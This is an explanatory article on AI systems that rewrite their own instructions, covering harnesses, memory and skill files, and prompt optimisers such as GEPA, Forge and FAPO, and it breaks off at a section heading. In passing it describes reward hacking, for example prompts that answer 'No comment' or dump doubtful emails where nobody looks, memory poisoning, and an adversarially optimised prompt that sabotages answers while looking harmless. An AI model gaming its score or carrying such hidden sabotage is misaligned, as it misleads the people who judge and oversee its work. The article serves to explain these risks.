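# AI systems that write their own instructions, and how reliable they are

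## What it means for an AI system to write its own instructions

Self-prompting means letting an AI system write or revise instructions that it, or another model it directs, will follow. It developed around large language models, which are programs that take in text and generate text. Some systems try dozens of wordings of a task before release and keep the best one. Others store lessons from finished work, save whole procedures for reuse, or write instructions for helper models in the middle of a job. People once wrote nearly all of this text. When a system writes part of it, the instructions in use may no longer be the ones that somebody tested and approved, so a model's good record is not enough to show that the system is reliable.

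### Prompts, agents and harnesses

A prompt is the text that tells a language model what to do. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the question is only part of the prompt. The company that runs the chatbot has usually put a system prompt before the question, which applies to every request and covers things like tone and forbidden subjects.

An agent is a language model that acts over many steps by using tools (a web browser, a database, a program that sends email) and reading the results. Because the model produces only text, it needs a harness, the software that turns some of that text into actions, feeds the results back, stores files and supplies the instructions. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, describes it as the infrastructure that "mediates between model output and external action". Sources define the term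 differently. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* puts the system prompt under "scaffolding" and keeps "harness" for the loop that calls the model and decides when to stop, while *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats the two words as synonyms. The wider sense, which includes the system prompt, is more useful for self-prompting, because the harness holds the text the model has written for itself between one call and the next.

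Wording matters because a model receives its instructions as part of the same text from which it generates its next words, so changing the instructions changes which words are likely to follow. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) recounts a famous case from 2022 involving InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Starting the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" raised its score on a set of arithmetic word problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. The phrase makes the model more likely to write out its working than to give only an answer, and the later steps can then build on the earlier ones.

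Many newer models work in steps without the cue, but phrasing still affects how well they perform. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, the latest of them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and gave each task in five rewordings with the same meaning, as in "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". Most of the models handled simulated tool failures and altered data formats well, but sensitivity to rewording varied a good deal between models and was modestly lower in the newest.

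The harness also affects the results, as Liu illustrates with WildClawBench, a test in which experimenters swap harnesses while keeping the task and workspace fixed. This is why Anthropic insists that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the model and harness together. A success rate of 80% describes a particular model in a particular harness under particular instructions. If the system then rewrites the instructions, the 80% was measured on a version no longer in use.

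### Four kinds of self-written text

| Text | When the system writes it | How long it lasts | Whether a person normally sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten task prompt | Before release, while running test cases | Until a new version replaces it | Usually: a developer can read the finished prompt, though seldom the rejected drafts |
| Notes between tasks | During a task, after it, or on a schedule | Across sessions, until the system or a person edits them | They are open to inspection, but often nobody reads them before they take effect |
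| Skill file | After a task, or when someone asks for a reusable procedure | Until someone changes or removes it; the agent loads it when a task calls for it | Often, if it sits among a project's reviewed files; less surely if the agent saves it unprompted |
| Instructions during a run | In the middle of a task | Usually until the run ends | Rarely at the time; afterwards, if the harness keeps a record |

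Rewritten task prompts are the easiest to supervise. A prompt optimiser, a program that uses a model to propose new prompts and keeps those that score better, finishes its work before any customer meets the result. Its output is one text, which a developer can compare with the old one and refuse. (GEPA, the best-known recent optimiser, belongs with the experiments on prompt rewriting.)

Notes are harder, because they change while the system is in use. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts each session with no memory of the last, and two kinds of file carry knowledge over. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user writes CLAUDE.md files, which hold rules and coding standards, and the model writes "auto memory", which holds build commands, debugging insights and preferences it has inferred from corrections. At the start of every session, the harness loads the rules and the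 first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes. Both are loaded as "context, not enforced configuration", so the user's rules have the same standing as the model's notes. For blocking an action regardless of what the model generates, Anthropic directs users to a hook, a check that the harness runs before a tool runs.

A system can also rewrite its whole set of notes. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes "dreaming", a scheduled process added to the company's hosted agent service in May 2026. It goes through past sessions and stored notes, looks for recurring mistakes and reorganises the notes accordingly. Customers choose whether the changes take effect automatically or wait for review. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, the process can read up to 100 past sessions and builds a new set of notes while leaving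 the old set intact, so customers can compare the two or go back to the old one.

A skill file is a stored written procedure, sometimes with scripts. A note might record that the sales database uses American dates, while a skill for the monthly sales report would describe the whole job, from querying the database to laying out the charts. An error in the skill would recur every month. Liu lists altered skill files and project files among the risks of the harness, using the terms "memory poisoning" and "procedural drift", and wants institutions to treat skills from outside like any other software component from a supplier.

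The shortest-lived text is probably the least visible. In Anthropic's service, a lead agent can split a job among specialists, each with its own prompt and tools, and developers can afterwards trace which agent did what. Compaction is a less obvious case. The harness condenses a long session history so the work can continue within the model's limits, and the resulting summary affects which instructions the agent follows. If a user said early on to leave the archive folder alone and the summary omits this, that instruction no longer directs the agent. Liu warns that compaction can leave auditors unable to see how the history changed.

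### The loop, followed through one example

The same cycle can produce any of these texts. For example, an assistant might sort a firm's customer emails into four folders: billing, technical fault, cancellation and other. Its prompt is one sentence that names the folders. The figures below are invented.

1. **Attempt.** The assistant sorts 200 old emails.
2. **Score.** A grader (whatever scores an attempt, here a short program) compares the results with the folders that staff chose at the time. They agree on 164, or 82%.
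3. **Find the cause.** A model reads the 36 misses and looks for a pattern. Eleven are messages such as "stop charging my card, I'm leaving", which the assistant filed under billing.
4. **Rewrite.** The model adds a sentence: if the customer wants to end the service, choose cancellation, even where the message mentions a payment.
5. **Keep or discard.** The old and new prompts each sort another 200 emails, which the model that did the rewriting has never seen. The old prompt gets 163 right and the new one 175, so the new one stays.

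The fresh emails in the last step are a held-out test. They show whether the new sentence works beyond the first batch or merely fits its quirks. They can also reveal new errors, such as sending "I'll cancel unless you fix my router" to the wrong team. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* says the main purpose of a test suite is to catch such damage, because knowing that a new prompt has not made the agent worse overall matters more to the developer than a gain of 2%.

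Notes and in-run instructions often don't go through the fifth step. If a staff member corrects the assistant on Tuesday, it can store a lesson and follow it on Wednesday, even though no one has tested the lesson by sorting the same emails with and without it.

### Origins, 2022–2023

Two research systems, Automatic Prompt Engineer and Reflexion, set the pattern for AI systems that write their own instructions. Automatic Prompt Engineer, which Zhou and colleagues published in November 2022, gave a model a few examples of inputs and outputs, had it propose some 50 instructions that could explain them, tested each one and kept the one that scored highest. With InstructGPT, the selected instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 short language tasks in the test set. Further rounds of variation on the best candidates added little. In Reflexion, which Shinn, Berman and colleagues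 published in 2023, the system writes its instructions between attempts at a task instead of before release. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt and a self-reflection model writes down what went wrong. In one text-based household game, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It took the mug but failed to get the lamp working and ran out of options. It stored a note that the lamp was on desk 1, and on the second attempt it went there and succeeded. The agent kept only its last one to three notes and discarded older ones to make room, without checking whether any note had helped. The design is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) builds a Reflexion agent that also keeps at most three notes and discards the oldest first.

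AutoGPT, which Toran Bruce Richards released on 30 March 2023, introduced a wide public to in-run instructions. The user supplied a role and a few goals, and GPT-4 worked towards them under a fixed prompt, which a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, reproduces in full. At every step the model had to return a plan, a criticism of its own work and one command from a list. One of these commands, "start_agent", required the model to write a prompt for another agent. When the poster ran the prompt by hand with the goal of a short story about flowers, GPT-4 looked up what various roses symbolise, then started an "Idea Generator" agent but left the symbolism out of that agent's prompt. The poster fixed this by adding a field for earlier results, and later concluded that the extra agents were unnecessary. The prompt ruled out "user assistance", but the setup guide in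 *Auto GPT* explains that users could authorise commands singly or in batches, or choose a continuous mode. AutoGPT became known for getting stuck in repetition. When developers returned to loops in 2026, they had far stronger models.

### Who writes, who sets the goal and who judges

A model writes the instructions in all of these systems, but they differ in who or what sets the goal and judges the result. In the email example, the firm sets the goal, and the result is judged against past decisions by its staff. In AutoGPT, the user set the goal, but the model that wrote the instructions also criticised the work and declared the task complete. In Anthropic's "outcomes" feature of 2026, a person writes a rubric, the agent does the work, and a separate grader model checks the output without access to the agent's reasoning.

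Reliability depends most on the goal and the judge, because they determine which instructions the system keeps, and no later step corrects their errors. A poor writer mainly slows the process. Zhou and colleagues found that small models produced good instructions less often than large ones, but still produced some when the researchers sampled enough candidates, and the selection step then picked those out.

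The same paper contains an early example of a faulty goal. When the researchers selected prompts purely for truthful answers, they got prompts that led the model to reply "No comment", which is never false but does not help anyone. The email assistant could fail in the same way. If the firm judged it by how few emails staff later move to another folder, a prompt that sent every doubtful message to "other", where nobody looks, would score very well. Raising the measured score in a way that does not serve the purpose behind it is usually called reward hacking.

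For the judge, the best early evidence comes from Reflexion's programming tests, in which GPT-4 wrote checks for its own code. Accuracy rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, but fell from 80% to 77% on another set, MBPP. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to the checks. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed them were wrong, against 1.4% on HumanEval. They also tested the parts of the method separately on 50 hard problems in the Rust language. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. With written reflection but no checks it solved 52%, because it kept editing programs that already worked. With checks but no reflection it stayed at 60%, and with both it reached 68%. The differences from 60% are only four problems each, so their exact sizes mean little, but it is a convincing explanation that a system needs to be able to check whether its work is right in order to stop editing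 at the right time.

Judges that people build go wrong as well. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, and had to drop 24 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. On the remaining 26, the agents' accuracy went up across the board. A prompt optimiser working with all 50 would have favoured prompts that reproduced the mistakes. Anthropic reports a stranger case, in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and failed a flight-booking test with what the company considers a better solution for the customer. (The airline might see it differently, which is really a question about the goal.)

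No type of grader is ideal. In Anthropic's comparison, program checks are fast, cheap and repeatable but reject valid answers in an unexpected form. Model graders can handle open-ended work, but their verdicts vary and need calibrating against people's. Human experts set the standard but are slow and expensive, so a loop that needs hundreds of verdicts will rarely use them for more than a sample. A partial remedy is to have the grader examine the test too. *Grader Agent*, a set of grading instructions from a toolkit for making skills, also requires the model to point out weak checks, because passing one "creates false confidence".

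### What counts as reliable

Reliability has four parts in what follows: average success, consistency between runs, behaviour on unfamiliar cases, and staying within limits.

Average success, the share of attempts that reach the goal, is the figure people usually quote in favour of a new prompt, but it doesn't show how consistent the results are. Suppose two assistants each succeed 75% of the time. One always handles the same three tasks in four and always fails the fourth. The other succeeds on any given task three times out of four, apparently at random. Staff can learn to work around the first assistant's failures. The second has only about a 42% chance (0.75³) of getting the same task right three times in a row.

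Consistency measures that difference. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, compute (2p − 1)² from its success rate p, and average the results over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The first assistant above scores 1 and the second scores 0.25.

Unfamiliar cases include reworded requests, changed data formats and kinds of task that were absent when the system tuned its instructions, such as a first product recall for the email assistant. For rewordings and format changes, Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy under the changed conditions by accuracy under the original ones, so a score of 0.9 means that accuracy fell to 90% of its original level. Testing how the system handles new kinds of task requires tasks unlike those used in tuning.

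Staying within limits means observing the rules whether or not the task succeeds, such as never issuing a refund without an identity check. The same researchers score this by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity, from 0.25 for minor to 1 for grave, and subtracting the product from 1. This average can mislead badly, because an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a grave violation in 1%. For this reason, they keep safety out of their overall score and make it a hard constraint that safety must not deteriorate.

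Their own definition differs slightly. It leaves out average success, since a more capable system can be less consistent than a weaker one, and it adds predictability, meaning whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. On that definition, overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of new models up to mid-2026 while accuracy climbed, although the newest models broke rules markedly less often. How much reliability is enough depends on whether someone checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant if someone does, but unacceptable if its output takes effect unchecked.

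## Experiments in which a model rewrites a prompt against a score

Rewritten task prompts are the easiest kind of self-written text to study, because researchers can compare scores before and after the rewrite. Later researchers usually try to beat a method called GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presented it as an alternative to reinforcement learning, a common way of adapting a model to a task.

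Reinforcement learning runs the model on tasks thousands of times and adjusts its weights (the numbers inside the model that training sets) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt provides only a single score. If a program fails to compile, the score is 0, and training doesn't use the compiler's message about the faulty line. GEPA leaves the weights unchanged and gives that message to a model, which uses it to rewrite the prompt.

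### How GEPA works

GEPA needs a system with at least one prompt in it, some training tasks, a grader and a budget of rollouts. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. Its record, with the reasoning, tool calls and results, is a trace. The procedure resembles the email assistant's loop, with more bookkeeping:

1. GEPA divides the training tasks into two sets. The feedback tasks supply material for rewriting the prompt, while the selection tasks supply only scores. GEPA runs the starting prompt on every selection task and records each score separately.
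2. It picks one of the prompts found so far as the parent. If the system contains several prompts, GEPA works on them in rotation.
3. It runs the parent on three feedback tasks drawn at random and saves the traces.
4. The grader gives each attempt a score and a written comment. If the system has to find documents, the comment lists the relevant ones still missing. If it has to obey formatting rules, the comment lists the rules it kept and the rules it broke.
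5. A model receives the current prompt, the traces, the scores and the comments. It works out which part of the prompt could have led to the failures and writes a replacement.
6. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same three tasks. If the average score goes up, the prompt joins the pool and GEPA scores it on every selection task. Otherwise GEPA discards it.
7. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out. GEPA then returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection tasks, and the researchers measure it on test tasks that played no part in the search.

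Scoring uses most of the budget. A rewrite that fails step 6 uses six rollouts, three with the parent prompt and three with the new one. A rewrite that passes uses another 300 on the benchmarks with 300 selection tasks. With only three tasks in step 6, a worse prompt can pass by luck, but it is unlikely to become the final prompt because the selection set is much larger.

In step 5, the rewriting model receives a short instruction to identify "all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and put it in the prompt, along with any strategy that worked and would work elsewhere. The finished prompts therefore tend to read like briefings for a new colleague. If people have graded earlier answers and explained their verdicts, GEPA can also use those explanations as comments.

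Another version merges candidates from two lines of descent. If each line has improved a different prompt in the same system, say the one that writes search queries and the one that summarises results, the merged candidate takes the better version of each.

### Choosing which prompt to rewrite

An optimiser that always rewrites its best prompt tends to get stuck. Agrawal and colleagues show one run in which the first rewrite improved on the original prompt, but no later attempt improved on that rewrite before the budget ran out.

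GEPA instead keeps any prompt that scores highest on at least one selection task, unless another prompt does at least as well on every task and better on some. The more tasks a prompt leads, the more likely GEPA is to pick it as the next parent. Here is the rule at work on three prompts and four tasks, with invented scores:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
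| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | **1.0** | 0.50 |
| B | **0.8** | **0.8** | 0.4 | **1.0** | 0.75 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | **0.9** | 0.5 | 0.55 |

Prompt A shares the top score on task 4, but B equals or beats it on all four tasks, so GEPA drops A. That leaves B, which has the top score on three tasks, and C, which has it on one. GEPA picks B as the next parent with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4.

A method that chose parents by average score would never go back to C. But C does well on task 3, where B does badly, so some of its wording probably suits tasks of that kind, and a rewrite might keep that wording and repair the rest. The rule only governs the choice of parents, so if the budget ran out now, GEPA would still return B.

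The rule for choosing which prompt to rewrite seems to matter a lot. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA with its own rule gained an average of 12.44 points over the starting prompt. It gained 6.05 points when it always rewrote the best prompt, and 5.11 when it kept the top four.

### From one line to a page

HotpotQA, one of the test tasks, consists of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The system under test searches with the question, summarises what it finds, and writes a second query for whatever is missing. The original prompt for that second query was one line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query."

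With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA turned this line into a page of advice under headings. The new prompt instructs the model to use the second query to look for connected subjects that the summary mentions and the question does not, rather than simply rephrase the original question, which the first search has already used. In one of the prompt's examples, the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question concerns the wider region, so the query should name the region, as in "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". In another, the summary covers a song and the question asks about the album, so the query should target the album.

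A competent developer could have written all of this after watching the system fail a few dozen times. GEPA saves the developer the watching. Together with changes to the system's other prompts, the rewrite raised the HotpotQA score from 38% to 69%. Much of the new text describes this particular search system, though, and a firm that replaced the search system would have to check the advice again. (The Madeira example probably comes straight from a training question.)

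Prompts tuned on one model can also improve another model's results. Agrawal and colleagues took the prompts that GEPA had produced with Qwen3 8B and ran them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. The average score rose 9 points over the starting prompts, compared with 12.19 points for prompts that GEPA had tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. One would expect this if the prompts mostly describe the task rather than the model.

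### What earlier optimisers contributed

GEPA combines ideas that earlier methods had introduced separately. Automatic Prompt Engineer generated a batch of prompts and kept the best. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, introduced OPRO, which added a history of earlier prompts and their scores. At each step the model receives this history, sorted from worst to best, and proposes up to eight new prompts. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this produced "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". Google's PaLM 2-L scored 80.2% with that prompt, against 71.8% with "Let's think step by step". *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023), also from DeepMind and published the same month, described a system that also rewrites the instructions it uses to rewrite prompts. It reached 83.9% on the same model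 and benchmark with a prompt consisting of the word "SOLUTION" and a stray quotation mark.

People are poor at guessing how well a prompt will score. Zehle, Heiß and colleagues (2025), in *promptolution*, print two prompts that ask a model to solve a school maths problem in steps and mark the final answer. The prompts mean almost the same thing, but Llama 3.3 70B scored 37.6% with one and 53.8% with the other.

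DSPy and TextGrad extended the search to systems with several steps. DSPy is a programming framework that finds worked examples to place in each step's prompt. Its optimiser MIPROv2 chooses instructions and worked examples together, using a statistical model to predict which combinations will score well. TextGrad passes written criticism back through the steps of the system. GEPA also uses written criticism, but it leaves out the worked examples and chooses which prompts to revise by their scores on individual tasks. Without the examples, its prompts are up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which makes each request cheaper because providers charge by length.

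### The original results, in points

Agrawal and colleagues used six benchmarks: HotpotQA, HoVer (finding the articles needed to check a claim), IFBench (obeying exact instructions, such as mentioning a word at least three times), PUPA (getting help from an outside model without leaking personal data), and the maths problem sets AIME and LiveBench-Math. HotpotQA and HoVer each had 150 feedback tasks, 300 selection tasks and 300 test tasks. AIME had 45 problems for feedback, 45 for selection and only 30 for testing, which they ran five times each.

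All the experiments used two small models from 2025, both since superseded. The table gives average test scores over the six benchmarks, with the gain over the starting prompt in brackets.

| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 45.23 | 53.03 |
| Reinforcement learning | 48.91 (+3.68) | – |
| MIPROv2 | 47.84 (+2.61) | 58.67 (+5.64) |
| TextGrad | – | 59.14 (+6.11) |
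| GEPA | 54.85 (+9.62) | 65.22 (+12.19) |
| GEPA with merging | 52.40 (+7.17) | 66.36 (+13.33) |

These gains were given in the 2025 paper as per cent, but they are differences between scores, so the correct unit is percentage points. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2026) corrected the unit in the abstract of *GEPA* for the version published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They report that GEPA beat reinforcement learning by 6 points on average and by up to 19. The average gain is the difference between scores of 54.85 and 48.91, a relative improvement of 12%. It was measured only on Qwen3 8B, and GEPA did worse than reinforcement learning on AIME, scoring 32% against 38%.

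GEPA's often-quoted gain of 13 points, against 5.6 for MIPROv2, comes from the version with merging, run on GPT-4.1 Mini. On Qwen3 8B, merging cut the IFBench score from 38.61 to 28.23, well below the 36.90 of the original prompt. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that merging came at the wrong point in the run. Averaged over all six tasks, GEPA without merging led MIPROv2 by 7.0 points on Qwen3 8B and 6.6 on GPT-4.1 Mini. The lead of more than 10 points given in the paper's abstract is true of only some individual tasks.

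The claim of "up to 35 times fewer rollouts" comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and reinforcement learning used 24,000. But GEPA kept searching after that, because there was no way to tell that it wouldn't find a better prompt. Its full IFBench run took 3,593 rollouts, and its average over the six benchmarks was 3,936, about a sixth of what reinforcement learning used. Neither method improved the IFBench score much. GEPA gained 1.7 points and reinforcement learning lost one. HotpotQA is better evidence for GEPA, which used 6,871 rollouts there and scored 19 points higher than reinforcement learning.

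Even at a sixth, the reduction is large, and GEPA doesn't need access to the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI don't release. The GEPA runs on GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86 for all six benchmarks. That price probably matters more to most businesses than the comparison with reinforcement learning, which they wouldn't have attempted anyway.

Results were more mixed in an outside comparison by Zehle and colleagues, who allowed each optimiser a million tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), worth less than 15 cents with the model they used, Gemma 3 27B. GEPA raised the GSM8K score from 78.1% to 84.7%, but on SST-5, a test of sorting sentences by sentiment, it scored 42.0%, below the 44.6% average of three unoptimised prompts. Such a small budget with default settings may not suit GEPA, and some of the same researchers developed CAPO, the method that came first on both tasks. Still,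 the SST-5 result shows that an optimiser can return a prompt that performs worse than an unoptimised one.

### Forge: writing new tasks as well as new prompts

GEPA and its predecessors keep the training tasks fixed. Once the prompt works on most of them, few failures are left to learn from. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) addresses this with Forge, which searches for prompts much as GEPA does but also writes new training tasks.

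Forge labels every failure with a general description. In AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps, an agent had to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 16 followers. It followed five and missed a sixth because it read only the first page of results. On another task, it accepted only two of ten payment requests for the same reason. Forge labeled both failures "incomplete paginated search". If the selection score does not improve for 15 rounds, a model writes new tasks based on the recent descriptions, and a separate checker admits only those that are correct and relevant.

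The new tasks come in four types. Yuan and Qian illustrate them with a HotpotQA question about the actor who played Marty McFly in *Back to the Future*. The system answered "Michael J. Fox", but the answer key had "Michael Andrew Fox".

| Type | New task | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive: the same correction applies | Full biographical name of another actor | Willard Carroll Smith II |
| Negative: the correction would be a mistake | Professional name of the actress born Caryn Elaine Johnson | Whoopi Goldberg |
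| Boundary: one condition changes | The Fox question again, now asking for his professional name | Michael J. Fox |
| Stress: distractors make it harder | Full name of the musician who wrote "Manic Monday", with articles about other people called Prince | Prince Rogers Nelson |

With only positive cases, the prompt might require full legal names everywhere. The negative and boundary cases show where the rule stops applying.

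Yuan and Qian had GPT-5.5 write prompts for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a smaller open model from 2026. Their method, Forge, raised the average test score across eight benchmarks from 55.66 to 72.18, a gain of 16.52 points. In the same comparison, MIPROv2 gained 7.70 points, GEPA gained 9.67, and ACE, which maintains a playbook of notes, gained 11.60. Forge scored highest on six of the eight benchmarks.

Yuan and Qian's test of Forge's parts suggests that which tasks are added matters more than how many. Prompt search alone scored 64.17. Adding tasks generated from randomly chosen training examples lowered the score to 62.38. Tasks based on the failure descriptions raised it to 68.24, and the four types raised it to 72.18. Forge's tasks also helped GEPA, whose HotpotQA score rose from 66% to 75% with the same search budget.

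The results come from one run per method, and most of the benchmarks had about 100 test tasks, so a single answer moves a score by about a point. The gain over the starting prompt is too large to be noise, but the ranking of the optimisers on any one benchmark is less certain.

### FAPO: changing the system when the prompt is not the problem

*FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026) describes a Cisco tool of the same name that puts an agent, Claude Code, in charge of the search. Claude Code runs the system being optimized, traces each failure to the step where it began, and proposes one change. A separate reviewing agent checks that the change stays within the permitted scope, leaks no test data and doesn't alter the scoring. Claude Code starts by changing the prompts. If the failures have a cause that prompts are unlikely to fix, it may change settings or add steps to the system.

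FAPO beat GEPA in 15 of 18 comparisons (six benchmarks on three models), and its average lead across all 18 was 14.1 points. The lead averaged 33.8 points in the six comparisons where FAPO's agent changed more than the prompts. On HoVer it added more rounds of search, and on IFBench it added code that enforces the required format. In the other twelve, where the agent changed only prompts, FAPO won nine and led by an average of 4.3 points, calculated from the published scores.

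This is perhaps the most useful finding of the 2026 work for anyone about to optimise a prompt. If the answer must contain a word three times, a few lines of code can check for it every time, and no wording will be as dependable. The advantage depends on the agent noticing that code can do the check. On IFBench with Gemma 3 12B, FAPO averaged 62.3% over three runs, with a standard deviation of almost 29 points. Kassianik and colleagues attribute such wide spreads mainly to whether a run found a change to the system or only changed prompts.

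Cisco's repeat of the GEPA experiments also shows how much a gain depends on the starting prompt's score. With GPT-4.1 Mini on IFBench, GEPA finished at 52.7% in the original paper and 54.8% in the repeat. But the starting prompts scored 47.8% and 25.7%, so the gain was 5 points in the original and 29 in the repeat. The newer GPT-5.4 mini had lower starting scores than GPT-4.1 Mini on four of the six benchmarks, partly because it often gave very short or malformed final answers that the grader could not read. In such cases, a prompt that fixes the format greatly raises the score without making the model any better at the task.

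*Modular Prompt Optimization* (Sharma and Henley, 2026) restricts what the model may rewrite. It divides a prompt into fixed sections for role, context, task, constraints and output format, and a model revises each section separately. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, this raised scores by 4.3 points with Llama 3 8B and 1.7 with Mistral 7B. TextGrad, which revised the prompt as a whole, scored slightly below the untuned prompt with both models. The models are small and old, and the gains are modest, but a reviewer can tell which section a change belongs to.

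### What a higher score means

These experiments support the claim that a rewritten prompt often beats the original by a useful margin on fresh tasks from the same source, under the same grader. The margin varies a lot between tasks. Rewriting works best with a steady stream of similar work and a reliable answer key. One of Cisco's tests, which involved matching descriptions of security flaws to standard categories in 827 test cases, comes close to these conditions. Rewriting the prompt raised GPT-5's accuracy from 72.1% to 76.1%. For a specialised security model, including the phrase "standard NVD abstraction level" added two points. The NVD is the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, and the phrase indicates how finely its staff usually classify flaws.

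Scores on the tasks used during the search tend to run high, so the test score is the right one for a vendor to quote. In the same Cisco test, GPT-5 gained 7 points on the development cases and 4 on the test cases. In Forge's AppWorld run, the selected prompt raised the selection score from 60.2% to 92.5%, but the test score only from 66.6% to 84.7%.

An exception is when the search already includes every task that needs doing. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA with GPT-4o to write fast code for an AMD chip, and deliberately let GEPA tune the prompts on the same programs GPT-4o had to write. Average use of the chip's vector hardware rose from 4.25% to 30.52%. The researchers needed only those programs and could measure their speed directly, so it didn't matter whether the prompts would help with anything else.

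There is much less evidence about unfamiliar tasks. Of GEPA's six benchmarks, only IFBench was designed to test them, with 58 kinds of constraint that were absent from the training data. GEPA's gains there were among its smallest, at 1.7 points on Qwen3 8B and 4.9 on GPT-4.1 Mini, and merging pushed the score below that of the starting prompt. Most of the 2026 gains also came from a strong model writing prompts for a weaker one. GPT-5.5 wrote Forge's prompts for a much smaller model that ran with its reasoning mode off. It is less clear whether the strongest models gain as much from rewritten prompts, and some re-tests on newer models found no improvement.

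The grader also limits what a higher score shows, as with the faulty answer keys in τ-bench. Most people would accept "Michael J. Fox" as the actor who played Marty McFly, but the answer key had his full name, so Forge counted the answer as a failure and wrote new tasks to correct it. Part of the gain on such a benchmark comes from the system learning the habits of whoever wrote the key. That may be what a firm wants if its own staff wrote the key, but it may be worthless otherwise.

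Agrawal and colleagues also reversed GEPA's objective, rewarding prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME problems while still describing the task correctly. The resulting prompt scattered trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins among the instructions. Correct answers fell from 76% to 10%. The model may well have solved many of the problems, but it ended most replies with the placeholder text from the formatting rule instead of a number. A reviewer would probably have found the prompt odd but harmless, so reading a prompt without running it isn't enough to tell whether it works.

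A single score can also hide a tradeoff between two aims. PUPA's grader combines answer quality with the amount of personal data leaked, and GEPA raised the combined score from 78.6 to 94.5 on GPT-4.1 Mini. A bank would want the leakage figure separately, because better answers would not make up for exposing a customer's details.

In Cisco's HotpotQA run, the agent found that 13 of the starting prompt's failures came from wordy answers and eight from the model declining to answer. It first asked for brevity, which raised the selection score from 39% to 66%, then added a rule that the model must always answer, which raised the score to 70%. That rule is sensible on HotpotQA, because a refusal scores zero and a guess might be right. In a system that advises customers about their insurance, the same rule would make the model guess instead of saying "I can't find that in your policy". A firm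 that wants the system to decline in such cases has to score a wrong answer below a refusal before the optimiser starts.

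## Why some prompt improvements are real and others are noise

A rewritten prompt can outscore the original because it is better, or because the model got more answers right by chance during the test. Most models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt and question can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out how much each cause contributes to the differences between prompts' scores. Their result helps explain why prompt optimisers work on some tasks and fail on others, and why the top-scoring prompt in a search usually looks better than it is.

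### Splitting a score into quality and luck

Suppose an optimiser compares N prompts. It runs each one on the same K questions and collects M answers per question, so every prompt gets KM answers. A correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Four more symbols are needed:

- pₙₖ is the probability that prompt n produces a correct answer to question k.
- qₙ is the true quality of prompt n, meaning the average of pₙₖ over the K questions. An unlimited number of answers would reveal it.
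- sₙ is the measured score, the share of the KM answers that were correct.
- eₙ is the luck in that score, sₙ − qₙ.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. An answer with success probability p lies 1 − p above its mean with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. Its variance is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). This is largest, at 0.25, when the model succeeds half the time, and zero when the result is certain. Averaging KM independent answers divides the variance by KM:

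variance of eₙ = [average of pₙₖ(1 − pₙₖ) over the K questions] / KM

Luck averages zero whatever the quality of the prompt, so the two variances simply add up:

expected variance of the measured scores = (N − 1)/N × [average variance of eₙ] + [variance of qₙ]

The factor (N − 1)/N appears because the spread is measured around the scores' own average, which is also partly luck. With 16 prompts it is 15/16, close enough to 1 to ignore. The first term is noise, which shrinks as 1/(KM). The second term is the signal, meaning the real differences between prompts. Collecting more answers to the same questions does not change it.

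Suppose an optimiser tests each prompt on 30 questions, with two answers to each, and the success rate is near 50% on every question. The noise variance of a prompt's average score is then 0.25/60, or about 0.0042, which gives a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. If true quality varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points, the signal variance is 0.02², or 0.0004, about a tenth of the noise variance. The optimiser would need 0.25/0.0004 = 625 answers per prompt to make the noise variance equal to the signal variance. With 16 prompts, that is 10,000 answers per round, and a search may run for hundreds of rounds.

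### Why the winner looks better than it is

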